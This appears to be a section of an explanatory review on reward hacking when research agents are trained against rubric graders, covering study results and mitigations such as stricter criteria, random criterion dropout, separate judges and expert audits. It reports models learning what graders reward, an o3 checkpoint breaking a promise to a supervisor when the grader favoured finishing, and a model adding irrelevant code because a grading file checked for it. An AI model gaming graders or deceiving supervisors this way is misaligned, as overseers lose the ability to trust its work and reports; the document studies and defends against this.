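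Hiding the rubric is not enough to prevent this. The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study never saw their rubrics during training, but they could still learn from the rewards which habits scored well. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole run afterwards gives an agent a less fixed target than using a set procedure. Their agent took fewer shortcuts than its rivals in the examples they read, but those were examples where the judge had favoured it most.

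### When the grader and the developer disagree

An agent may do good work because its developers want it, or because it expects the grader to reward it. These motives look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

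Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The team repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These rates do not describe released models, which go through further training, and the task was not scientific research.

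Exact grading does not remove the problem. The grader in the documents graded code automatically. In another example from the same training run, a model found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. An agent trained on exact answers can likewise raise its grade by copying or memorising them.

Scientists will want to use agents on questions that have no grader. If an agent got a high benchmark score by learning what the grader rewards, that score may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves on those questions.

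### Stricter criteria, changing rubrics and separate judges

Goel and colleagues made their grader stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses first. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as to be specific and to have no overlooked flaws. In a test with a smaller model, removing the guidelines lowered the share of criteria met, as judged by a stronger model, from 29.7% to 19.8%. The team also capped plans at 750 words, because longer plans have more chances to meet a criterion. The grader was still poor at recognizing needless cost and effort, which probably explains why experts found the plans less feasible.

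*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Yang and colleagues instead left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would earn reward every time. Leaving out half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Leaving out criteria also can't penalize a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover. Shao and colleagues' changing rubrics can add a penalty for one, such as copying sources word for word, but only if the model writing the rubrics detects it.

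A separate judge can show when to stop training. In Goel and colleagues' main experiment, the training grader's scores kept rising after about step 120, but a stronger judge's scores no longer kept pace, so the team used the version from step 100. This works only if the second judge is better than the first and its scores are not used in the reward. Goel and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a judge and would need human experts.

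### What experts can add

Experts cannot supply the reward for 37,000 runs, but they could audit the reward by reading a sample. Reading 20 runs at each of ten points in training would take about 200 hours, at an hour per run, and cover about 0.5% of the runs. If the experts' scores stopped rising while the reward kept rising, the developers would have reason to stop training. With only 20 pass/fail verdicts at each point, the margin of error on the pass rate could be as large as 22 percentage points, so the audit would catch a collapse like the one on science questions more reliably than a slow decline. Experts should also read some of the highest-scoring runs, where successful shortcuts are most likely.

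Experts' comments can become new rubric criteria. Bansal and colleagues propose having experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, then turning the explanations into four weighted criteria and checking these against the experts' verdicts before training. Falck and colleagues asked the researchers behind four papers to comment on Faraday's replications, and one complained that the agent had chosen a test problem that was "probably too easy". A criterion based on this complaint could require a scaled-down experiment to be hard enough to distinguish the competing methods.

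Once a criterion is part of the reward, a rising score on it is no longer independent evidence of better work. Developers therefore need to keep some of the experts' criteria out of training, and some experts should read traces without a list of criteria.
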